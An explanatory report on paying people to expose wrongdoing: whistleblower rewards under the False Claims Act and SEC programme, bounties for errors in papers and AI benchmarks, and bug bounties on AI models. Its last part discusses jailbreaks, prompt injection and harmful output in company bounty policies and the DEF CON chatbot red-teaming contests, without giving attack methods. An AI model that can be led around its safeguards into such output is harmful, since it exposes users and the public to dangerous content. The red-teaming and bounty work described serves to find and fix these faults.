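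Suppose a hospital bills the government $10 million for scans it never performed. Triple damages would be $30 million. If the government joins the case and the whistleblower's share is 20%, the whistleblower gets $6 million. A whistleblower who wins the same sum without the government gets between $7.5 million and $9 million. Companies that settle usually pay less than the full $30 million, which reduces the whistleblower's reward.

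The larger share doesn't always make up for the government's absence. If the relator's share rises from 20% to 27.5% but the chance of winning drops from 80% to 50%, the expected payment falls from $4.8 million to about $4.1 million. The relator also has to find lawyers willing to fight the case without the government's help.

Whistleblowers filed 1,297 qui tam suits under the False Claims Act in the year to September 2025, up from the previous record of 980 a year earlier. Settlements and judgments under the Act also reached a record of more than $6.8 billion, including more than $5.3 billion from qui tam suits, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Healthcare accounted for over $5.7 billion of the total.

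The government has not received all of this money. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the total includes large judgments under appeal, among them $1.6 billion against the drug maker Janssen. That case is a qui tam suit, so the relators' figure could drop by almost a third if Janssen wins.

### Tipping off the SEC

The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US financial reform law, set up the SEC's programme. A whistleblower gives the SEC original information about a breach of securities law, and the SEC decides whether to act on it. If the SEC wins more than $1 million in sanctions, the whistleblower can apply for 10–30% of everything it collects, including the first $1 million.

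If the SEC orders a company to pay $10 million and collects $8 million, the whistleblower would get between 10% and 30% of the amount collected, or $800,000 to $2.4 million. Under a rule in force since December 2020, the SEC normally pays the full 30% if it expects that to be $5 million or less and the whistleblower has done nothing to justify a cut, so this whistleblower could expect $2.4 million. The whistleblower would get nothing if the SEC had ordered only $900,000 in sanctions.

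A useful tip can also earn nothing if the wrongdoer doesn't pay. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who explained complicated transactions, identified key witnesses and saved staff a lot of time. The SEC granted an award but had not yet collected any money, so it paid nothing.

| | False Claims Act | SEC programme |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | False claims on federal money | Breaches of securities law |
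| Who can bring the case | The government or the relator | Only the SEC |
| Reward | 15–30% of the recovery | 10–30% of the sanctions collected, if the SEC orders more than $1 million |
| Latest annual figures | 1,297 suits, and over $5.3 billion from qui tam suits (2025) | About 26,000 tips, and over $158 million for 65 people (2026) |

The SEC's award figures for the year to September 2026 compare well with those for 2025, when it awarded $60 million to 48 people. But Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) also shows that the SEC's enforcement actions fell by 24%, to 348, and that the money it won in them fell to $1.095 billion, from $17.9 billion in 2025 ($2.7 billion after adjustments). Awards lag behind enforcement, because whistleblowers can apply only once a case has succeeded. Even if whistleblowers had prompted every 2026 case and the SEC collected every dollar,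 their rewards from those cases couldn't exceed about $330 million.

Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, describes the SEC as stingier with its awards than before but still strongly supportive of the programme. Smoak's law firm represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in larger awards.

### Does the money make the difference?

Large recoveries don't prove that rewards uncover more fraud, because some whistleblowers would have come forward without a reward and the government would have found some of the frauds itself. In the healthcare comparison in an earlier section, employees revealed a larger share of frauds where they could file qui tam suits. This suggests that money matters, but the comparison rests on only seven cases.

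*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) makes a better comparison. The False Claims Act applies nationwide, but each federal appeals court interprets it for its own region, and whistleblowers have a better chance of being paid where the courts are friendlier to them. In the study, whistleblowers filed more suits in those regions. The government also investigated those suits for longer and joined a larger share of them, and more of them ended in a settlement. If better odds of a reward had mainly attracted worthless suits, the government should have joined a smaller share.

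Friendlier courts raise the expected reward, but they may also make a company more likely to settle a case of the same quality, because it has more to fear from a trial. The government's decision to join is therefore better evidence of the additional suits' merit than a settlement is.

In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, the economist Jetson Leder-Luis studied how successful whistleblower suits affected spending by Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans. He compared spending on the kind of care at issue in a suit with spending on other care that had followed a similar path beforehand, and attributed any gap that opened after the suit to the suit. Medicare's savings over the following years were far larger than the settlements.

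Suppose hospitals overbill Medicare by $100 million a year for a certain treatment, and a relator wins a $60 million settlement from one of them. If this scares the other hospitals and total overbilling halves, Medicare saves $250 million over five years. The relator's reward is based on the $60 million, so it may be much too small compared with the benefit to the public. But Leder-Luis studied successful suits, which probably deter more fraud than the average suit. Some of the savings might also come from doctors who stop providing useful treatment for fear of being accused.

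The evidence on the SEC's rewards is more indirect. *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) compares companies that already faced a similar threat before Dodd-Frank introduced the rewards in 2010 with companies that didn't. Several states had their own false claims laws, which could cover fraud at a company if the state's pension fund owned its shares. Accounting fraud fell more at the companies that were newly exposed to whistleblower rewards, as it should if the rewards deterred managers.

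Offering any employee who reports fraud the chance of a multimillion-dollar payment is a much bigger change than suspending the price tests on short sales. But pension funds choose which shares to buy, so the two groups of companies in Berger and Lee's study could have differed in other ways. Researchers also see only the frauds that are detected. Rewards should increase the share of frauds detected, which would hide some of their deterrent effect.

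### Objections to paying insiders

In *Myths and Numbers on Whistleblower Rewards* (2021), Nyreröd and Spagnolo reviewed the common objections to these schemes and concluded that many have little supporting evidence or contradict the existing evidence. The SEC's figures allow a partial check on four of these objections.

Critics worry that rewards will overwhelm the authorities with weak accusations. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in 2025, and roughly 12,000 came from two people, who had sent more than 14,000 the year before. It also refused awards to 275 people, several times as many as it paid. Some had never given the SEC the information they wanted a reward for, and others had given information that the staff did not use.

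But a worthless tip earns nothing, and the SEC can permanently bar anyone who makes three or more frivolous claims for an award. It barred five people in 2025. Bad tips can also be quick to discard. Spending five minutes on each of the 12,000 would take 1,000 hours, or about half a year's work for one person. The bigger worry is a flood of plausible tips that each take a day to check. Whistleblowers' lawyers already say that AI is causing a surge of tips, though they expect some of these to lead to good cases (Jarvis, 2026, *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*). Relators have more reason to be selective, because a lawsuit costs far more to file than a tip.

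Another objection is that employees who hope for a reward will go straight to the government, so the company never gets a chance to fix the problem. The SEC doesn't require whistleblowers to tell their employer first, but it may raise their percentage if they do. In a $20 million case, going from 20% to 25% would add $1 million to the reward. Whether employees report internally first probably depends on how their company has treated earlier complaints. A company that wants to hear about its problems first can make it safe to report them, and it has more reason to do so if its employees could go to the government instead.

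Rewards that grow with the damage might also tempt a whistleblower to wait. If the hospital's false bills rose from $10 million to $12 million over the next year, a relator with a 20% share would receive $7.2 million instead of $6 million. But later relators generally can't sue over the same fraud, so a relator who waits could lose the reward to a colleague who files first. If the chance of that is more than one in six, the relator does better to file now. The chance is small when only one person knows about the fraud, so delay is most tempting then. The SEC can cut the award of anyone who waits unreasonably long, and did so eight times in 2025.

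People also object to paying accomplices. The SEC reduced four awards in 2025 because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. Accomplices often have the best evidence, and may be the only witnesses, which is a reason to pay them even though paying them nothing would feel fairer. Rewards also make a fraud harder to run, because anyone the organiser recruits could later report it for a reward. Someone who helped to plan the fraud needs to receive a smaller reward, or people might start frauds in order to report them.

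None of these objections justifies abolishing the rewards, but agencies need staff to enforce the rules that address them. An agency with too few investigators could build up a long queue of tips and expose little new fraud, however generous its rewards.

### The constitutional challenge to qui tam suits

Relators decide whom to sue and what to argue in the government's name, although the government has not appointed them. In a 2023 dissent quoted by Seyfarth, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the arrangement had long inhabited "something of a constitutional twilight zone". Two other Supreme Court justices agreed that the court should consider its constitutionality in a suitable case.

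The best-known challenge arose from a 2019 suit by Clarissa Zafirov, a family doctor in Florida. She accused her employer, other medical providers and several insurers of making Medicare patients look sicker on paper so that the government would pay more for them. The government declined to join, and Zafirov pursued the case herself. On 30 September 2024 Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle dismissed it. She held that a relator is an officer of the United States and so, under the Constitution, must be appointed by the president, a department head or a court.

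The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed this decision on 1 September 2026. According to the National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo*, the court reasoned that an officer must hold a "continuing position" established by law, and that a relator doesn't hold one. Four other appeals courts also consider qui tam suits constitutional.

But the ruling settled only the question of appointment. The defendants also argue that qui tam suits take executive power from the president and prevent the president from ensuring that the laws are faithfully carried out. The Eleventh Circuit sent both arguments back to the lower court. The defendants had until 30 November to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The Supreme Court has less reason to take it now, because the appeals courts don't disagree and part of the case is still undecided.

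Janssen's appeal against a $1.6 billion judgment uses the same constitutional arguments and may get there first. A New Jersey jury had found for the relators, who accused the company of paying kickbacks and promoting HIV drugs for unapproved uses. The appeals court heard arguments in March 2026, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*. The challenge was still pending in October, when Mondaq's *The Eleventh Circuit Overturns The Zafirov Decision On FCA Qui Tam Constitutionality* described the judgment as the largest ever in a case that the government had declined to join.

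If the Supreme Court struck down qui tam suits, the government could still sue under the False Claims Act, but whistleblowers could no longer pursue the cases it turned down. The SEC's programme would probably survive, because its whistleblowers only supply information and the SEC brings every case.

### Protecting AI insiders, or paying them

Most new AI laws and bills on whistleblowers would protect them without paying them. California's SB 53 bans developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees nationwide who report AI dangers. Like the Illinois ban on retaliation, neither offers a reward, so an engineer who expects to be quietly passed over for the next job may still say nothing. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned retaliation in 2002, employees revealed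 a smaller share of the frauds that came to light at large companies.

The proposed Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward people who report the smuggling of advanced American AI chips to countries such as China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, would run the programme. People whose original information led to a penalty would receive 10–30% of the money collected, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). The programme copies the SEC's and should pay for itself out of new penalties, according to IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*. If a tip led to a $50 million penalty, for instance, the government would keep at least $35 million.

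Insiders would be especially useful here, because the bureau is reportedly reluctant to impose civil penalties without evidence that a company knew it was breaking the rules. A customs record may show where a chip went, but an employee may have the email in which a manager approved the sale. In a case Lawfare describes, an outside research firm, TechInsights, discovered that the chip maker TSMC appeared to have manufactured a processor for Huawei, a Chinese company. TSMC then reported the violation to the American authorities, but by then millions of chips had reached China. An employee with a reason to speak up might have stopped the shipments sooner.

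The Senate passed the whistleblower bill unanimously in May 2026. A House committee had approved the House version in April, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025), but the bill has yet to become law. In early December congressional leaders agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence package, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The whistleblower bill isn't among the three listed in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

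### When a false claim about AI already earns a reward

If a false claim about AI won federal money, an insider can sue without a special AI law. Suppose a company sells a federal agency a system for reading benefit applications. The company charges $5 million and promises an error rate of no more than 2%, but its own tests show 8%. An engineer who saw the tests could file a qui tam suit. If a court decided the faulty system was worth only $3 million, the government's loss would be $2 million. The court would triple that to $6 million, and a 20% share would give the engineer $1.2 million.

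The tests matter because the Act covers only knowing falsehoods. If the company had believed its 2% figure, the engineer would probably get nothing, even though the claim was false.

Cybersecurity is a close parallel, since it also involves promises about how a technology works. The Justice Department pursues contractors who knowingly fail to meet the government's security requirements. It recovered more than $52 million in such cases in 2025, three times as much as the year before, according to Covington's *Justice Department Announces Record Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries* (2026). That was less than 1% of the money recovered under the False Claims Act that year.

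The SEC's programme applies when a company misleads its investors. If a start-up raises money by passing off its clerks' work as AI, one of those clerks could report the company. Securities law also covers shares in private companies, so whistleblowers can earn a reward for exposing companies that short sellers can't bet against.

The whistleblower doesn't have to be an employee. The SEC accepts information based on "independent analysis", so an outsider might qualify by testing a model and showing that its developer had misled investors about it. In an earlier example, a short seller with a $5 million position made only $50,000 by proving that Anthropic had misreported a safety test. If the SEC collected a $20 million penalty over a false statement like that, an outsider who had reported it would get $2 million to $6 million. For a $4 million award, a search costing $150,000 would be worthwhile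 if the chance of a payout were above about 4%, before any legal costs.

Even 4% may be too high. The outsider would have to show that the statement was false and mattered to investors, and then persuade the SEC to act. Less than 7% of the SEC's 235 stand-alone cases in 2026, or at most 16, were against listed companies or their subsidiaries.

Many false claims about AI safety would fall outside both schemes. A developer might tell the public that its model refuses to help with biological weapons when it knows the refusals are easy to get around. If the model isn't sold to the government and the claim doesn't mislead investors, neither scheme pays anyone to expose it. The Illinois ban on misstatements about catastrophic risk won't change this, because it gives whistleblowers no share of the penalties.

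## Can bounties pay for finding errors in research and benchmarks?

People can offer rewards for finding their own errors where the law offers none. The computer scientist Donald Knuth pays $2.56 for every error that readers find in his books. He explains in *Frequently Asked Questions* that he chose this sum because 256 pennies make one "hexadecimal dollar", in the base-16 numbers that programmers use. Drozd (2019) writes in *I Got a Knuth Check for 0x$3.00* that an error can be anything "technically, historically, typographically, or politically incorrect". Drozd found three in *The Art of Computer Programming* and earned $7.68.

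Most readers kept the cheques as trophies. Knuth noted in a 2008 post, quoted in Now I Know's *The $2.56 Trophy*, that they had cashed only 9 of the first 275 he had sent since the beginning of 2006. If each cheque was for one error, he paid $23 for 275 corrections instead of $704. But readers also displayed the cheques with his bank details visible, and fraud forced him to stop sending them. Since 2008 he has sent certificates from the imaginary Bank of San Serriffe, whose website lists the recipients. In *Recent News*, Knuth promised to find a way to pay real money to anyone who preferred it.

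Few authors could copy Knuth's scheme. A cheque from him impresses other programmers, which is worth far more to the recipient than $2.56, and readers trust him to judge their reports fairly even though he wrote the work, pays the rewards and decides which reports qualify. The psychologist Ruben Arslan invited anonymous reports of errors in his own papers and received one, which led to a published correction. He then put half of a grant towards cash bounties, as he explains in *Bug Bounty Program*.

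### Paying reviewers to check published papers

In 2010 the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper that became influential in European arguments for austerity. Three years later Thomas Herndon, a doctoral student trying to reproduce the results for a class assignment, noticed that a key calculation included only 15 of the 20 countries it should have. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the error but stood by their conclusion. Malte Elson, a psychologist at the University of Bern, argues in Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* that science can't rely on coincidences like Herndon's discovery.

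In February 2024 Elson, Arslan and another psychologist, Ian Hussey, started a programme called ERROR, modelled on the bounties that software companies pay. They choose highly cited papers, at first only in psychology, because an error in such a paper misleads the most people. They ask the authors' permission, partly because only the authors can supply the data and code. Authors can't nominate their own papers or pick the reviewer.

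| Who | For what | Payment (Swiss francs) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Checking the paper | Up to 1,000 |
| Reviewer | Errors found, by severity | A bonus of up to 2,500 |
| Authors | Answering questions and supplying data | 250 |
| Authors | If the reviewer finds only minor errors or none | Another 250 |

A franc was worth about $1.16 at the time. A reviewer who finds nothing still receives at least $285, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Cash reward for finding errors in influential articles*. So only the bonus rewards finding errors, and the rest of the payment resembles an auditor's fee.

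The fee probably matters more to reviewers than the bonus. If one review in fifty earned the full bonus, it would add an average of only 50 francs to the pay for each review. Jan Wessel, a neuroscientist and the first author to go through the process, thinks $1,000 would persuade a postdoctoral researcher on $58,000 a year to look for errors in a paper, which is a little less than a week's pay. But many suitable reviewers are doctoral students or postdocs, who could lose much more than 2,500 francs by embarrassing a senior colleague.

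ERROR's payments to authors are too small to win over anyone who is reluctant. By August 2024 the team had selected 134 papers, but authors had agreed to a review of only 17. Few of the other authors replied, and some who did said that the data no longer existed or that they couldn't legally share it. At that rate, the team would have to select almost 800 papers to review the 100 it had planned. Authors who suspect a serious mistake have the most reason to ignore a request for review, so the papers that ERROR reviews are probably better than average.

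### What the reviewers found

For the first review, Russell Poldrack of Stanford University examined a 2018 paper by Wessel on how people stop themselves from acting. Poldrack focused on its survey of earlier studies and checked a tenth of them. He found miscopied values, overlooked papers and a coding mistake in a figure, none of which affected the results.

Wessel then had his trainees recheck every study in the survey. They found more mistakes and made some new ones, according to The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*. He also tried to calculate how likely it was that errors remained, and the results suggest that a paper can pass a paid review and still contain some. The Transmitter gives a 52% chance that he and a trainee had both made the same error without noticing, while Nature reports a 96% chance of at least one remaining error in the data.

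A 2018 paper by Hehman and colleagues on police killings in the United States had a more serious error. They had concluded that police killed a more disproportionate number of Black people in regions where white residents had stronger implicit racial prejudices and stereotypes, even after allowing for demographic differences. The reviewer, Will Lowe, objected that they had measured the disproportion by subtracting one share from another.

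Suppose Black people make up 2% of the population and 4% of people killed by police in one region, and 20% and 40% in another. Their share of those killed is twice their share of the population in both regions, but subtracting the two shares gives 2 points in the first and 20 in the second. The measure therefore partly reflects the Black share of a region's population. With a better adjustment for population, the link with prejudice was no longer statistically significant, though a link with stereotypes about weapons remained. *Error report for: Hehman et al. (2018)* classes this as a major error affecting a core conclusion and recommends a correction.

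Other reviews found less. *Error report for Lades et al. (2020)* describes moderate errors that affected many of the reported results, though probably only slightly, and recommends a correction. The reviewers of a 2014 paper by Cikara and colleagues and a 2017 paper by Joel and colleagues found only minor problems, such as typos, rounding and small transcription errors.

The programme is far behind schedule. Elson had published four reviews by July 2025, including the Hehman review, according to Gelman's *The ERROR project* (2025). To complete 100 in four years, the team would have needed to publish about one every two weeks.

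ERROR has a total budget of 250,000 francs, or 2,500 francs for each planned review, according to the University of Bern's *ERROR*. A paper with no serious errors costs up to 1,500 francs in fees to the reviewer and authors, and one that earns the reviewer the full bonus costs up to 3,750. The budget can therefore cover all the planned reviews only if most find little. These are planned costs, not actual ones, and *ERЯOR*, by Elson, Hussey and colleagues, still lists estimating the benefits relative to the costs as a goal. Elson argues that research funders should pay for such checks because they waste money on faulty studies and miss the chance to fund better ones.

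ERROR itself decides how severe an error is, and a recommendation to retract is enough to earn the reviewer the largest bonus. But only a journal can correct or retract a paper, and the editor of Wessel's journal decided his errors didn't warrant a correction. Tying the bonus to the journal's decision would make reviewers wait for editors who may be slow or unwilling to act. In a post on Bluesky, ERROR quoted researchers who had reported serious concerns about 172 clinical trials to journals in 2019. More than five years later, the journals had retracted 22 of them.

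### A reward of $2.6 million for an outsider

In January 2024 Sholto David, a British molecular biologist, published a blog post about signs of image manipulation in papers from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. He was an outsider who found the evidence in the published images. Dana-Farber then sought to retract six studies and correct 31 others, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Dana-Farber Cancer Institute to Pay $15 Million to Settle Fraud Allegations*. Senior leaders of the institute, including its chief executive, Laurie Glimcher, had co-written some of the papers.

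That April David filed a qui tam suit. According to Retraction Watch's *Dana-Farber settles suit alleging image manipulation for $15 million* (2025), Dana-Farber agreed in December 2025 to pay $15 million and admitted that researchers had used "misrepresented and/or duplicated" images and data to support grant applications. The US Department of Justice announced that David would receive $2,625,000, or 17.5% of the settlement. This is about 900 times ERROR's largest bonus. ERROR welcomed the result but said it couldn't compete with bounties of that size.

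David could sue under the False Claims Act, and so earn a reward, only because Dana-Farber had applied for federal grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. HHS OIG's *Dana-Farber Cancer Institute Agrees to Pay $15 Million to Settle Fraud Allegations* summarises the government's case that the institute made materially false statements and certifications in connection with those grants between 2014 and 2024. David would have earned nothing for finding the same images if a charity or a drug company had paid for the experiments.

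The Act covers only knowing falsehoods, so a relator also couldn't have sued over an honest mistake like Hehman and colleagues' choice of measure. But an honest error can do as much harm as a fraud when other researchers or governments rely on it. Most of the errors that ERROR looks for are honest, so its small bounties and the large legal rewards rarely cover the same cases.

David had published his findings about three months before he sued, so the money may not have been his reason for looking, though it may influence other people more. His lawyer, Eugenie Reich, told Times Higher Education (*The British lawyer using US courts to fight research fraud*) that inquiries had risen and that she had "many more than I can work on right now". A shortage of lawyers who understand research could therefore limit the number of suits.

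The law firm WilmerHale's *Recent False Claims Act Settlement Highlights the Importance of Vetting Federal Grant Applications* (2025) advises research institutions to check applications for false or misleading statements before submitting them. If they follow this advice, the settlement will also have prevented some errors that no outsider would have found.

### Wrong answers in AI benchmarks

AI developers support many of their claims with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks or questions with official answers. When an official answer is wrong, a model that gives the right answer loses a point. If a share e of the official answers is wrong, a model's reported score is

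(1 − e) × a + e × b

Here a is the model's accuracy on questions with correct official answers, and b is the share of wrong official answers it happens to match. Suppose 18% of the official answers are wrong, and a model gets 90% of the other questions right and matches 5% of the wrong answers. Its reported score is about 75%, so buyers would think it less capable than it is. A faulty automatic check can also make a model look less capable. In OSWorld, which tests whether models can use a computer, websites changed after the makers had written the checks, and this lowered scores on one group of tasks by 28%.

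Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields, in a paper of the same name. Its makers, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, first paid people to write hard questions and later paid people to find errors in them. They offered question writers a share of a $500,000 prize pool, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*. They kept only questions that the leading models had failed. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, considers this a likely cause of the errors.

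This could happen even if every question writer was honest. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong official answers, and the models can answer 80% of the sound ones. The filter removes 760 of the 950 sound questions, leaving 190. But it keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty questions, because the models "fail" them by not giving the wrong answer in the key. About 50 of the remaining 240 questions are then faulty, so the error rate has risen from 5% to 21%.

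Careful review could have removed the faulty questions, but reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to verify the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. In early 2025 the makers therefore offered a bounty to anyone who reported a significant error. Scale AI announced that the makers would judge reports by their validity, relevance and impact on the quality of the questions. After the bounty closed on 21 March, the makers deleted every question that someone had correctly reported, along with those easily answered by searching the web, and fixed the total at 2,500.

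Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* notes that models' scores on the final version were similar to their earlier scores. The errors could still matter, because a wrong answer key distorts results more as models improve. If the makers remove a tenth of the questions, all of which a model had failed, a score of 10% rises only to 11%, while a score of 80% rises to 89%.

The bounty also missed many errors. In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, published an audit of the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. It used one of its agents and independent experts to check the answers. Published research directly contradicted about 29% of the official answers and supported about half. The remaining fifth depended on interpretation. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

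FutureHouse couldn't have claimed the bounty for this work, which came out four months after the offer closed. It still had some interest in finding errors, because a benchmark with wrong answers is of little use for testing its own agents, and because the audit advertised what those agents could do. The exam's makers responded with their own check, which put the error rate in a similar group of questions at 18%, or 25% under a different rule for counting experts' disagreements. Even the lowest of these figures is high for an exam that had just been through a bounty.

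### Who paid, and who decided

| Finder | Who paid | Did the author have to agree? | Who judged the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knuth's readers | Knuth | He invited reports | Knuth |
| ERROR's reviewers | The University of Bern | Yes | ERROR |
| Sholto David | The US government, out of Dana-Farber's settlement | No | Nobody, as the case settled before a trial |
| Bounty hunters on Humanity's Last Exam | The exam's makers | They invited reports | The makers |
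| FutureHouse | No bounty was open | No | FutureHouse and its experts |

David and FutureHouse didn't need permission because they worked from published images and questions. ERROR does, because it needs data and code that authors often keep private. Funders and journals could remove most of this obstacle by requiring authors to publish their data and code, which would probably help ERROR more than larger bonuses would.

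*Let's pay referees to flag mistakes*, an opinion article in Times Higher Education, proposes that authors pay a bounty to referees who find errors in their manuscripts, whether or not the journal accepts the paper. This would give authors a reason to check their own work first. The payments would be hardest on young researchers with low incomes, which the article defends by arguing that they face the most pressure to cut corners. But referees would also have a reason to report trivial errors such as misplaced commas, and cautious authors might submit simpler papers rather than more accurate ones.

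For benchmarks, a bounty isn't necessarily cheaper than an ordinary check. If an expert charges $100 an hour and needs an hour per question, checking all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam costs $250,000, half of what its makers offered the question writers. If 18% of the answers are wrong and the expert catches them all, the check finds 450 errors at about $556 each. A bounty hunter who picked questions at random would need at least that much per error, and at that rate the bounties for all 450 errors would also total $250,000.

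Instead of picking questions at random, bounty hunters could start with those where several strong models agree with one another but not with the official answer. If 60% of those official answers were wrong, each error would cost only $167 to find, but nobody would have checked the other questions.

The exam's makers would still have to decide what counts as wrong. At $500 per error on the 321 chemistry and biology questions, they would pay about $29,000 if 18% counted as wrong and about $46,500 if 29% did. Choosing the definition that counts fewer errors would save them about $17,500 and make their exam look better.

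## What have bounties found in AI models?

Humanity's Last Exam could settle many disputes by comparing an official answer with published research. A developer that offers a bounty for harmful answers from its model usually has no comparable reference, and must first decide what counts as harmful. Bounties on AI models have still found real faults, mostly biases and ways around safeguards. But most companies pay for only a few kinds of fault, and some forbid participants from publishing what they find.

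### From security holes to harmful answers

Software companies were paying people to report security holes long before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. By convention, whoever finds a hole tells the company first, and publishes only after the company has had time to fix it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) cites earlier research which found that bounties bring in more reports, often for less than the company's own security work would cost.

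Suppose a bounty hunter finds that changing one digit in a web address opens another customer's bank statement. The bank's engineers can repeat the step and see the same statement. Everyone agrees this shouldn't happen, and a few lines of code will stop it. The bank can set the reward by the number of customers at risk.

Suppose a chatbot is comparing two equally good job applicants and prefers the one with a man's name. A single answer could be chance, so a bounty hunter has to try hundreds of pairs of names. If the chatbot picks the man 53% of the time, people will disagree about whether that is a fault worth paying for. The developer also has no faulty line of code to correct, and retraining the model might create a different bias.

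Even an obviously harmful answer can be hard to reproduce, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. If a harmful answer appears in a share q of attempts, the chance that a judge sees it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is 5%, a judge who tries ten times has only a 40% chance of seeing the fault, and so would reject a true report more often than not. The judge would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

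Piao and colleagues read the reporting policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products. Of these, 40% offered bounties, 16% took reports under published rules but paid nothing, and 36% had no reporting channel. Only 48 companies mentioned AI faults. The table shows how often their policies accepted or excluded some of the main kinds of fault.

| Kind of fault | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
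| Access to data that should be off limits | 9 | 0 |
| Actions that the user has no permission to take | 8 | 0 |
| Copying the model itself | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (smuggling instructions into text that a model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks (getting a model to give answers that its safeguards should block) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) | 1 | 6 |

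The faults near the top look most like ordinary security holes. When companies explained an exclusion, they most often said that the fault had no demonstrable impact or that the model was behaving as expected. Five companies objected that such faults can't be reproduced reliably, and two that they can't be patched. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is a fair reason not to pay for a jailbreak that produces a rude joke, but a weak one when the model explains how to make a weapon.

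Companies also differ in how they price AI faults. Of the 33 bounties with public rewards for AI faults, 20 used their ordinary price list. Nine paid more for AI faults than for most other faults of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI fault than for the worst kind of ordinary security hole.

### Paying for bias at Twitter

In autumn 2020 Colin Madland, a PhD student, noticed that Twitter's automatic image cropping favoured his own white face over a Black colleague's. He tweeted about it, and other users started testing the algorithm with their own pictures (Tech Brew, *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm*, 2021). Twitter analysed the model and confirmed that it treated some people unfairly. In May 2021 the company started showing ordinary photos uncropped.

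That summer Twitter offered prizes for finding other harms in the same model. Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) gave anyone with an account at HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for other organizations, a week to enter. Twitter shared the code and appointed four judges. It said it would reject any report of bias sent to its permanent security bounty.

The winning entry showed that the model tended to prefer slimmer, younger, feminine and lighter-skinned faces. The second-place entry found that it rarely picked out people with white hair in group photos, and the third found that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes. Madland had already noticed the preference for lighter skin, but the other findings went beyond his report, so the bounty probably added something to what Twitter's users had found for free.

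Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* reports that the hardest part was deciding how to score the entries. The scoring had to be concrete enough to compare entries but broad enough to cover harms the organisers hadn't thought of. Twitter gave different kinds of harm different numbers of points, so it had to decide in advance which kinds mattered more.

AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* objected that Twitter had opened only a relatively unimportant algorithm, which anyone could already test by posting pictures. Five winners shared $7,000, an average of $1,400 each, and the other participants received nothing. Twitter was giving up automatic cropping anyway, so embarrassing findings did it little harm. A bounty on the algorithm that chooses which tweets people see would have been a much bigger risk.

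### Two contests at DEF CON

In August 2023, 2,244 people at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, tested chatbots from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. They exchanged more than 165,000 messages with the models, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that each contestant had 50 minutes to attempt 21 tasks and that the winners got a graphics card.

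The contestants made 2,702 submissions. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reported that the chatbots were rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules but easy to lead into inaccuracies. CyberScoop was gloomier, concluding that the event had revealed wide gaps in the models' safety systems. A 50-minute session mostly shows what a visitor can do quickly, so it is poor evidence of how the models would fare against an expert who spent weeks on them.

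The 2024 event paid cash and concentrated on one model, OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes the event as less flashy than the previous year's and more concerned with how people report flaws. The 495 participants had to show that OLMo's documentation needed more detail on the model's purpose, capabilities or hazards. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), a panel from OLMo's own safety programme judged the reports.

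This design avoids some of the argument about what counts as harmful. If the documentation states that a model refuses to write malware, and a hunter shows that it complies in 30% of cases, the documentation is wrong and the panel doesn't have to decide whether 30% is acceptable. A developer could avoid such payouts by promising very little, but the OLMo rules partly prevented this by also rewarding people who found hazards the documentation should have mentioned.

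### Testing safeguards against weapons advice

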